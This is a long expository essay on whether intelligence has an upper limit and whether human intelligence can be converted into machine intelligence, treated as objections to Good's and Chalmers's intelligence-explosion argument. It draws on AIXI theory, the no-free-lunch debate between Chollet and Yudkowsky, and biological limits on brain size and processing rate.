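# Whether intelligence has an upper limit and whether human intelligence can be turned into machine intelligence: two objections to the intelligence explosion

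## The intelligence-explosion argument and the two objections

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines design better machines, and machine intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this remark among the forerunners of the argument. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism, and the philosopher David Chalmers later restated Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so that a critic has to say which premise is false.

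Two objections to the intelligence explosion are more fundamental than the usual disputes over dates. One is that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already close to it. The other is that human and machine intelligence cannot be converted into each other in the way the argument requires. Both objections appeared in print before the argument had its famous wording. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered a possible "ceiling" on machine intelligence, and an editor of the volume added a note to the essay that comes close to the second objection.

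### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, gave the short form in a research lecture at IBM: once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing an even better one, and from then on machines take over the problems of science and technology. The wording that everybody quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With the steps that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

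1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of people.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all of these activities, so it surpasses them at designing machines.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. So that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor is in the same position.

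If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. Good concluded that people would not have to invent anything more after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. (Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before this proviso.)

The argument depends heavily on Good's definition, which starts from a machine already far more intelligent than people. The four steps don't explain how anyone would build such a machine.

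### Chalmers's three premises and two assumptions

Chalmers covered the missing stretch with three labels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

- **Equivalence premise:** there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
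- **Extension premise:** if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Amplification premise:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, which is cautious compared with others who expect an explosion. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Someone can therefore expect governments to ban the research and still accept every premise. The objections about an upper limit and convertibility are different because they mostly concern whether the capacity exists. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count either as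 a defeater or as a limit on capacity.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately. The extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building intelligent systems that people can improve to get more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulation has the same weakness, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. He considers machine learning more promising, because people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

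The amplification premise restates Good's argument step by step. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If each machine can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, the gaps add up, and after enough generations the result is AI++. The whole argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

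Chalmers states openly that all three premises assume there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. Without these assumptions, "AI+" and "AI++" make no sense. He also stipulates that only behaviour counts towards intelligence. This sets aside the dispute over whether a machine could be conscious or really understand anything, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

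### Intelligence, speed and infinity

As Chalmers uses the term, a machine does not become more intelligent by doing the same thinking faster. He therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and traces the idea of a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

Suppose that designers double the speed of processors every two years, and that human-level machines then take over the designing. The machines' first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed passes every finite value within four years, even though no designer has become cleverer than a person.

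Now suppose that intelligence grows but speed does not. Each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, and the generation time (the time one round of this recursive self-improvement takes) stays at two years. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as one possible mark for AI++. Reaching it takes 49 generations, since 1.1^48 is about 97 and 1.1^49 is about 107. Such growth over 98 years would be startling, but hardly an explosion. If speed also doubles with each generation, the same 49 generations take less than four years. So in this example nearly all of the suddenness comes from speed, and an objection to one kind of growth may not apply to the other.

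In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as speed does here at the four-year mark. An intelligence explosion does not require a singularity in this sense. Chalmers accepts that the known laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, and he keeps the word "singularity" for Good's recursive mechanism. Others use it loosely for any technological change too fast to predict. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he described one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, which fits the loose usage better than Good's mechanism.

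### The first objection: an upper limit

The form of Good's four-step argument is not enough to establish its conclusion, because a parody with the same form predicts a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers reports the parody, which came from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper of the same main title. Let a superteacher be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and the explosion would unquestionably follow. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to produce the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns anyway, which would be an upper limit.

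An upper limit leaves the equivalence premise alone. People exist, so wherever the limit lies, it is not below the human level. What it does to the other two premises depends on its position:

- If the limit lies at the level of the most intelligent human, there can be no AI+, and the extension premise is false.
- If it lies somewhat higher, there can be AI+ but never AI++. The extension premise survives and the amplification premise fails.
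- If it lies beyond the mark for AI++, all three premises can be true, and the limit settles only where the explosion ends.

Where the limit lies matters more than whether it exists. The speed of light limits how fast anything can travel, but it is far too high to constrain aircraft design. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that no method can be extended without limit, which is probably true. But Muehlhauser (2012) replied that an explosion in Chalmers's sense needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. An opponent therefore has to show that the limit is too low to allow this.

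Good thought it "odds on" that intelligence has no ceiling, but his reasons were guesses about cost. In 1962 he wrote that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better". In 1965 he used similar reasoning to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. If the limit is at the human level, though, doubling the spending would not produce ultraintelligence, and Bowden's objection is much stronger.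 Good measured neither cost. He also guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The wrong dates don't refute his reasoning, but they are a reason not to rely on his cost estimates.

Chalmers argues instead that, because evolution was not directed at the greatest possible intelligence, it would be surprising if it had recently come close to it. According to Chalmers, McDermott accepts that it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the greatest possible, and he allows for hundreds of AI+. The open question between them is how far intelligence can exceed the human level, and an argument from improbability cannot establish whether it can go far enough for AI++.

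The limit may also be in people's ability to build intelligent systems. Far more intelligent systems may be possible, but people may be unable to build them, either because every small change to a system like ours makes it worse or because human ability to create intelligence happens to stop at the human level. Good considered this idea when he wrote that the ceiling for machines might last until artificially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. Such a limit would block the extension premise just as a true maximum would, but proving that greater intelligence is possible would not remove it.

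Even if intelligence in Chalmers's narrow sense has a limit, machines could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, with its hundreds of geniuses, achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to match hundreds of geniuses thinking about 158 million times faster. The example is extreme, and the real project also had to build factories, which fast thinking alone can't do. But Chalmers seems right that such a being would be many levels beyond us even if no single thought in it were beyond a human genius. Anyone who objects that intelligence has an upper limit has to say whether the limit also applies to large, fast groups of human-level machines.

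### The second objection: no convertibility

The editor's note of 1962 suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage over artificial intelligence in some very difficult fields, because they could draw clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language" (the editor had psychical research in mind). This could mean that no machine can have what a person has, or, more weakly, that a machine cannot do the person's job in the laboratory. A third complaint concerns whether human and machine intelligence belong on one scale. This report uses a separate word for each complaint.

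**Reproduction** is making a machine that can do what human intelligence does. Machines have not yet reproduced a trained airport dog's sense of smell. Instruments can detect many substances, but none does everything the dog does with its nose. If machines can never do everything human intelligence does, the equivalence premise is false. In a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) presents critics including the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who takes this position and argues that the brain is non-computational. Chalmers replies to objections of this type that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers might use it too.

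Refuting the equivalence premise would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chalmers points out that recursive self-improvement need not start at the human level. A system well below people overall could in principle set off the same sequence if it could design a system better than itself. He knows of no clear case of such a system, so this is more a possibility than a reply to the objection.

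**Comparability** means placing people and machines on one scale of intelligence. A decathlon combines a long jump and a 1,500-metre run into one score, but only because officials have decided how many points a centimetre and a second are worth, and a different table could produce a different winner. If every ranking of people and machines depends on such a choice, "more intelligent" has no fixed meaning and nobody can say whether an AI+ exists. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ at all. The published paper does define them, but with phrases such as "at least as intelligent as an average human", which presuppose the scale in question. In a small sign of this looseness, Awret's summary of the AI++ definition compares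 humans with ants, while Chalmers compares them with mice.

Chalmers also concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the measure has to match ordinary intuitions about who is more intelligent than whom. Researchers have proposed measures for arbitrary agents, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments. Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses some specific capacity G, such as programming ability, for which a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. If people can create systems with more G than their own, and enough G brings with it some other ability H that people care about, then G explodes and H increases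 with it. So if intelligence can't be compared across systems, the conclusion as Good and Chalmers worded it would fail, but a narrower explosion in programming ability and whatever goes with it would remain possible.

**Substitution** is using machine work in place of human work, above all in AI research. A self-checkout machine scans goods as well as a cashier does, but an attendant still has to approve each bottle of wine. With one attendant and twenty machines, customers buying wine wait for the attendant. If AI research has a step like that, better machines will shorten every other step, but the time each new generation of machines takes will depend on the people who do that one. Machines will then assist the research without taking it over, and Good's sequence of machines designing machines will never run without people. According to Awret's summary, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander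 holds a strong version of this view, which is that for the foreseeable future people will not build machines that design machines as well as people do.

A machine that reproduces everything a researcher does may still not substitute for the researcher, for instance if it costs far more to run than the researcher does to employ. Substitution can also happen without reproduction. Pocket calculators replaced much of human arithmetic though they couldn't do most of what clerks could, and a machine that lacked much of human intelligence might still be able to do every step of AI research.

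## Whether theory allows a highest possible intelligence

The clearest theoretical case for an upper limit comes from a mathematical definition of intelligence under which one agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who had already devised AIXI, set out the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a numerical score, they had to decide what counts as an environment, what counts as success, and how much weight to give each environment.

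### How the measure works

An agent and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, while guessing at random wins a third. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

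The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe. Chance is allowed, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
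- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Because 10 is the right answer on intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter conclude that using the razor is part of being intelligent and that a measure of intelligence should reward it.

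This weighting strongly favors simple environments. If one environment needs a program of 3 bits and another needs 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so a perfect performance in the simpler one adds 128 times as much to the score. Specialists therefore do badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well at chess but poorly in nearly every other environment, so its total would be very low. The score doesn't depend on how much computing an agent uses, so an agent that needs a planet full of hardware for each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves on a laptop.

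AIXI scores highest because of how Hutter defined it. Before each action, it considers every computable environment, weighting each by 2^(−K(μ)) adjusted for what it has observed so far. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and chooses the best. The measure is a weighted average of an agent's rewards, and AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises this average. Legg and Hutter admit that this is no coincidence, since they derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

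No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Nobody can compute an agent's exact score either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but nobody can be sure it has got there. They concede that this makes a practical test hard to build.

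### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, applies the theory to Chalmers's argument, most of which he accepts. If a maximally intelligent agent exists, intelligence has an upper bound, and at face value an intelligence explosion is impossible. He uses two games to approach the real-world case.

In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, no agent could behave more intelligently than one that followed the optimal strategy, which programs can easily learn by playing against themselves. Faster computers would let the agents play a trillion perfect games a second, but wouldn't make them play any better.

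Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter calls this search infeasible in our universe, though he adds that there might be enough matter to build an optimal chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player. In a chess world, programs could therefore in practice keep getting closer to a limit they never reach.

The real world resembles the chess world, with AIXI in place of perfect play. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if later rewards count for less. Such an agent needs only a table of AIXI's moves up to some finite point. The proof guarantees that this table exists but doesn't show how to fill it in. Hutter concluded in 2012 that the gain in score is bounded and that the real gain in intelligence is "possibly"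 bounded too, in which case there would be no explosion. But he also thought that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agent survives or transforms the universe, much as split seconds decide a race.

Part of this argument depends only on how intelligence is scored. Each environment gives a reward of at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. An exam marked out of 100 also has a highest possible mark, but that doesn't mean there is nothing left to learn. The games are better evidence, because a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't improve, but they show only that a closed task with fixed rules can have a best solution. Designing machines is not obviously such a task, and Hutter himself says that the scale of intelligence may have no upper bound in a world vastly richer than chess.

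### What a change of scale does to "infinite" intelligence

Suppose a chess program's score, I, is 1 for perfect play, and the best available program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. There is no explosion on this scale, because the score only approaches 1. If intelligence is measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, the same three programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score grows without limit as I approaches 1. If the programs reach perfect play in finite time, the new score has a mathematical singularity.

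But both scales rank the programs in the same order, and the programs play the same moves either way, so the infinity comes from the scale. A forecast of "infinite" intelligence therefore means little until the forecaster says which scale it uses and why. Chalmers's concession about logarithmic scales applies here too. The AI researcher Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth is linear on such a scale.

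Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more is only a tiny bit more intelligent. But which scale is better depends on the work. Suppose that I is the probability that a system gets one step of a long task right. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake. On a task of 500 steps where every step has to be right, a system at 0.99 succeeds less than 1% of the time, and a system at 0.999 succeeds about 61% of the time. For work like this, the last few thousandths matter more than everything before them, so the second scale describes the progress better. Even here, though, an infinite score would only mean never making a mistake, which a perfect tic-tac-toe player already achieves.

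### There is no best computable predictor

Hutter's maximum belongs to an agent that no computer can run. An older result by his co-author, Legg, suggests that there is no maximum among programs that can run. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the programs unlimited time, memory and data.

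But for each of these predictors, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every digit. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the digits before it. The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Legg also proved that a complexity only slightly above n is enough.

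Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences, but no simple predictor can learn all of them. For example, the rule "always predict 0" eventually succeeds on any sequence that ends in nothing but zeros, however complex its beginning.

Every computable predictor, then, can be improved on, because a slightly longer program can learn everything it learns and at least one more sequence. This is consistent with Hutter. The additional sequences become more and more complex, so they carry less and less weight in the universal measure, and the total stays below 1, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … stays below 1 however many terms one adds. A machine's weighted score is therefore limited even though there is no limit to what a machine can learn. It is far from obvious that the weighted score is the one to care about. The formula gives a negligible weight of 2^(−1,000) to an environment that takes 1,000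 bits to describe, but a disease with a mechanism that complex still matters to the patient.

Legg's theorem also poses a difficulty for the idea of an intelligence explosion, because more powerful predictors have to be more complex programs. A program can't produce a successor much more complex than itself by calculation alone, because "run the parent program" is already a short description of the successor. A series of self-improving machines would therefore have to take in data from the world, which is hardly an obstacle for systems that learn from data. But the theorem does count against the idea that a machine in a sealed room could become arbitrarily intelligent by rewriting its own code, at least in Legg's sense of prediction, which ignores computing time.

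### The arbitrary choice of reference machine

The weights in the formula depend on the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure, considered this a tolerable flaw in 2007. Changing the machine adds at most the length of a translation program to any K. They conceded that the ranking of agents can change, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple. In 2015 Leike and Hutter exposed the measure's most serious problem by showing that, without some restriction on the machine, the effect can be as large as the scale allows.

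The problem comes from environments that contain traps. *Universal Intelligence* already contains an example. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn, and hands it over if the player says "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say "Yes", and the questioner then shoots them. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter weren't worried by this, because the intelligent player still scores higher on average when simple environments are given more weight. But "simple" means "has a short program on the reference machine", and somebody could choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program.

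Leike and Hutter construct a machine of this kind for any computable policy. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. An AIXI with this reference machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward for doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns whether doing so would really end its rewards. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. Changing the measure instead of the agent can bring any computable policy, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

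If the rigged machine weights everything outside the threatening environment by about a thousandth, ordinary programs need only ten extra bits to run on it. Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a criterion that picks out the natural ones. Requiring a short translation to and from some respectable machine leaves open which machines are respectable. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

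This considerably weakens the case for an upper limit. Every reference machine still has a top score, but the behaviour that earns it and the distance between people and that score both depend on the machine. If human behaviour is computable, which Hutter assumes, then Leike and Hutter's proof also covers people. On some reference machine, a given person is almost the most intelligent agent possible. On another, where that person's first action leads into a trap, the same person is near the bottom.

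Other critics object to the weights even when nobody has rigged them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the more practical objection that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it, and says nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. The book adds that Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving, and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter have since shown that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards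 it and punishes its rival. An intelligence explosion would have to happen on Earth, so averaging over all computable environments seems an odd way to determine its limit.

### No free lunch

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, uses a related mathematical result to argue against the idea of general intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2018), he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. Chollet infers that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. In his view, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. If he is right, intelligences cannot be compared in the way Chalmers assumes.

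A small example shows why the theorem is true. Three coin tosses can produce eight sequences, which we count equally, and the task is to predict the third toss from the first two. There are four possible openings, and each is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. Any prediction rule, however sophisticated, is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases, the same as always guessing heads.

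Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objects to the words "count them equally". Someone who considered all sequences equally likely would still give tails a 50% chance after a thousand heads in a row. In our world, sequences are not equally likely, and some methods work more widely than others. The rule "heads with probability 0.73" is ideal for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A human can do all this and also spot the pattern HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only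 converge on a probability of one third for heads. Yudkowsky ranks the Solomonoff inductor, AIXI's counterpart for pure prediction, above humans because it would learn any pattern that has a short enough program, though no computer can run it.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument. The theorem applies to worms as much as to people, so if it proved that no machine can be more generally intelligent than a person, it would also prove that no person is more generally intelligent than a worm. As a commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* remarked, it is not much of a complaint that a superintelligence would be helpless in a universe of pure randomness. The relevant question is whether it would outperform people in our universe.

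Yudkowsky's ranking assumes that patterns with short programs are common, and which programs are short depends on the reference machine. This dependence is fairly harmless for prediction, because, as Leike and Hutter note, changing the machine changes a Solomonoff predictor's number of errors by no more than a constant. The predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so the data eventually correct a bad starting assumption. But what an agent sees depends on what it does, and if a bad assumption makes it afraid to open a door, it never sees what is behind it. Yudkowsky's order of generality is therefore better justified for predicting than for acting, and designing machines requires both.

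The computer scientist Boaz Barak also replied to Chollet in 2017, on the blog *Windows on Theory*, but did not discuss the theorem. Chollet had argued that a single human in a single lifetime can't design intelligence, since otherwise one of the billions of people who have lived would already have done it, and that most of what individuals achieve depends on the civilisation around them. Barak accepts that people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, but he disagrees with Chollet about the pace of progress. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to get further results. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He adds that a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up discovery, which is a milder version of Chalmers's Manhattan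 Project example.

### How far people are from the top

If intelligence has a limit, Hutter asks whether people are so far below it that a full explosion could occur before machines reached it, or so close that machines with enormous computing power would be "just more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so". In support of the second possibility, he notes that behaviour people called irrational has often made sense once somebody understood its goal, so humans may already be near-optimal at achieving their goals. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either", he writes. He doubts it because dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, in ways that go beyond speed, and he knows of no good argument that the series should stop with humans.

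The formula can't settle the matter, because nobody knows what a human being would score. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person's score might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms. If that were so in 2007, scores far above the human level were possible. But in that case, programs that could not have designed anything already matched or outscored people, so a high score would be poor evidence of the ability to design better machines, which Good's argument requires.

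Walsh argues that the limit on intelligence need not be far above the human level. Some limits, such as the speed of light, are fixed by physics, and others emerge from complex systems. His example of the second kind is Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships a person can maintain, which is inferred from a correlation between brain size and social group size in primates. Intelligence is also complex and may have limits of this sort. Walsh makes the separate point that some problems are too hard for any computer. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to the limit, but also no reason why the limit must be far beyond it. In 2016 he still expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years. A limit not far above human intelligence would threaten Chalmers's amplification premise but not his extension premise.

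Dunbar's number fits his argument poorly, though. It rises with brain size, so it looks more like a limit on a given brain than on intelligence in general, and engineers can build computers much larger than human brains.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that limits exist but may be so far away that nobody will reach them in practice. Progress would then look like an intelligence explosion to us even though it had an end. He accepts that some limits are close and gives the example of checkers, which programs have solved completely, so no further improvement is possible. He also suggests that the constants of physics may be changing, perhaps faster than intelligence grows, but this is too speculative to support his argument. On the main point he hardly disagrees with Walsh, who says that the limit may be near, since neither offers a way to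 estimate how far away it is.

On particular tasks, one can at least get a lower bound on the best possible performance. A careful adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Human Go players had a vast repository of recorded games and learned from childhood against stronger players, yet Yudkowsky recounts that the program AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. Evidently, a large community can work hard at a problem for a long time and remain well short of the best possible performance. Whether this is also true of AI research is harder to say, because there is no comparable program for designing AI systems to measure the researchers against.

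## Limits on human intelligence

Biologists know a good deal about what stops the human brain from getting bigger or faster. If people are near a limit because of the width of nerve fibres or the amount of food a brain needs, engineers who work with other materials aren't bound by it. But machines will face the same limit if it comes from something that all thinking requires.

### Why a bigger brain is not simply a better one

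Energy is the most obvious constraint, though probably not the tightest. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its daily energy, and according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, this energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons, against 86 billion in a human, and still has to eat for about eight hours a day. Cooking, which gets more calories out of the same food, may have helped our ancestors get enough energy for the extra neurons. The brain also has to get rid of about 15 watts of heat. But *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites calculations that food and heat alone are unlikely to stop the brain from growing until it reaches at least ten times its present size. Hofman doesn't think that the width of the birth canal sets the limit either.

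Wiring is a bigger problem. If every unit in a network connects to every other, U units need U × (U − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 100 need 9,900. A large brain can't connect every neuron to every other, and in larger brains each neuron connects directly to a smaller fraction of the others. Even so, the long-distance fibres (the white matter) take up a larger share of the space. They fill 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35% in a human, and Hofman predicts that they would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³, roughly twice the size of ours.

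Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibres. Thicker fibres with more myelin (fatty insulation) conduct faster, but they take up more room and push everything else further apart. The fastest fibres cross the human cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, but a brain has room for only a limited number of them.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel. *Brain death criterion and organ donation* gives the example of a 3,600-gram whale brain with fewer neurons than a 480-gram gorilla brain, because apes pack their neurons far more densely. But thin fibres conduct slowly and are noisy. The pores that generate the nerve signal sometimes open at random, and in a very thin fibre a few open pores are enough to set off a false signal.

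Some biologists think that noise also explains why brains need so many neurons, since averaging over many unreliable cells gives a reliable result. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, find this implausible. A single fibre of the optic nerve can time a signal to within a millisecond, and a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. So noise limits how small neurons can get, but it seems to have little effect on the neurons we have.

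Hofman estimated the brain size at which processing capacity peaks by measuring how the cortex and its wiring grow with brain volume in monkeys, apes and humans, then extrapolating to larger, hypothetical brains. Because the wiring grows faster than the brain as a whole, the cortex eventually leaves no room for other parts, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem. The space for these parts increases until the brain reaches about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the human volume, then shrinks to nothing at about 8,750 cm³. Hofman takes 3,500 cm³ as the point of maximum processing capacity and estimates that modern humans have about two-thirds of that capacity. An older model by Cochrane and colleagues, which he cites, is based on conduction speed and connectivity instead. It places humans 20–30% below the optimum, which they would reach at about twice their present brain volume. Together, the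 two models imply that the best brain of our type could process only 25–50% more than ours does.

These figures are uncertain because Hofman inferred processing capacity from the space left for the lower brain, and no such brain exists to test the inference on. He also allows that evolution might produce new structures. Diminishing returns from extra volume are better supported than any particular maximum. But they result from fitting living fibres into a skull, so they give no reason to think that a machine would stop improving at the same point.

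### Ten bits a second

In a paper published in *Neuron* in January 2025, Zheng and Meister estimated that people can use what they perceive at a rate of about 10 bits a second. They counted how many different things a person could do in a second, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, and converted the count into bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, so 10 bits distinguish about 1,000.

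An advanced typist, for instance, can type 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

The fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2^226 possible orders, and the 2018 world record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is only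 a round number. It is still tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more difficult problem, which is that all the measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never becomes an action.

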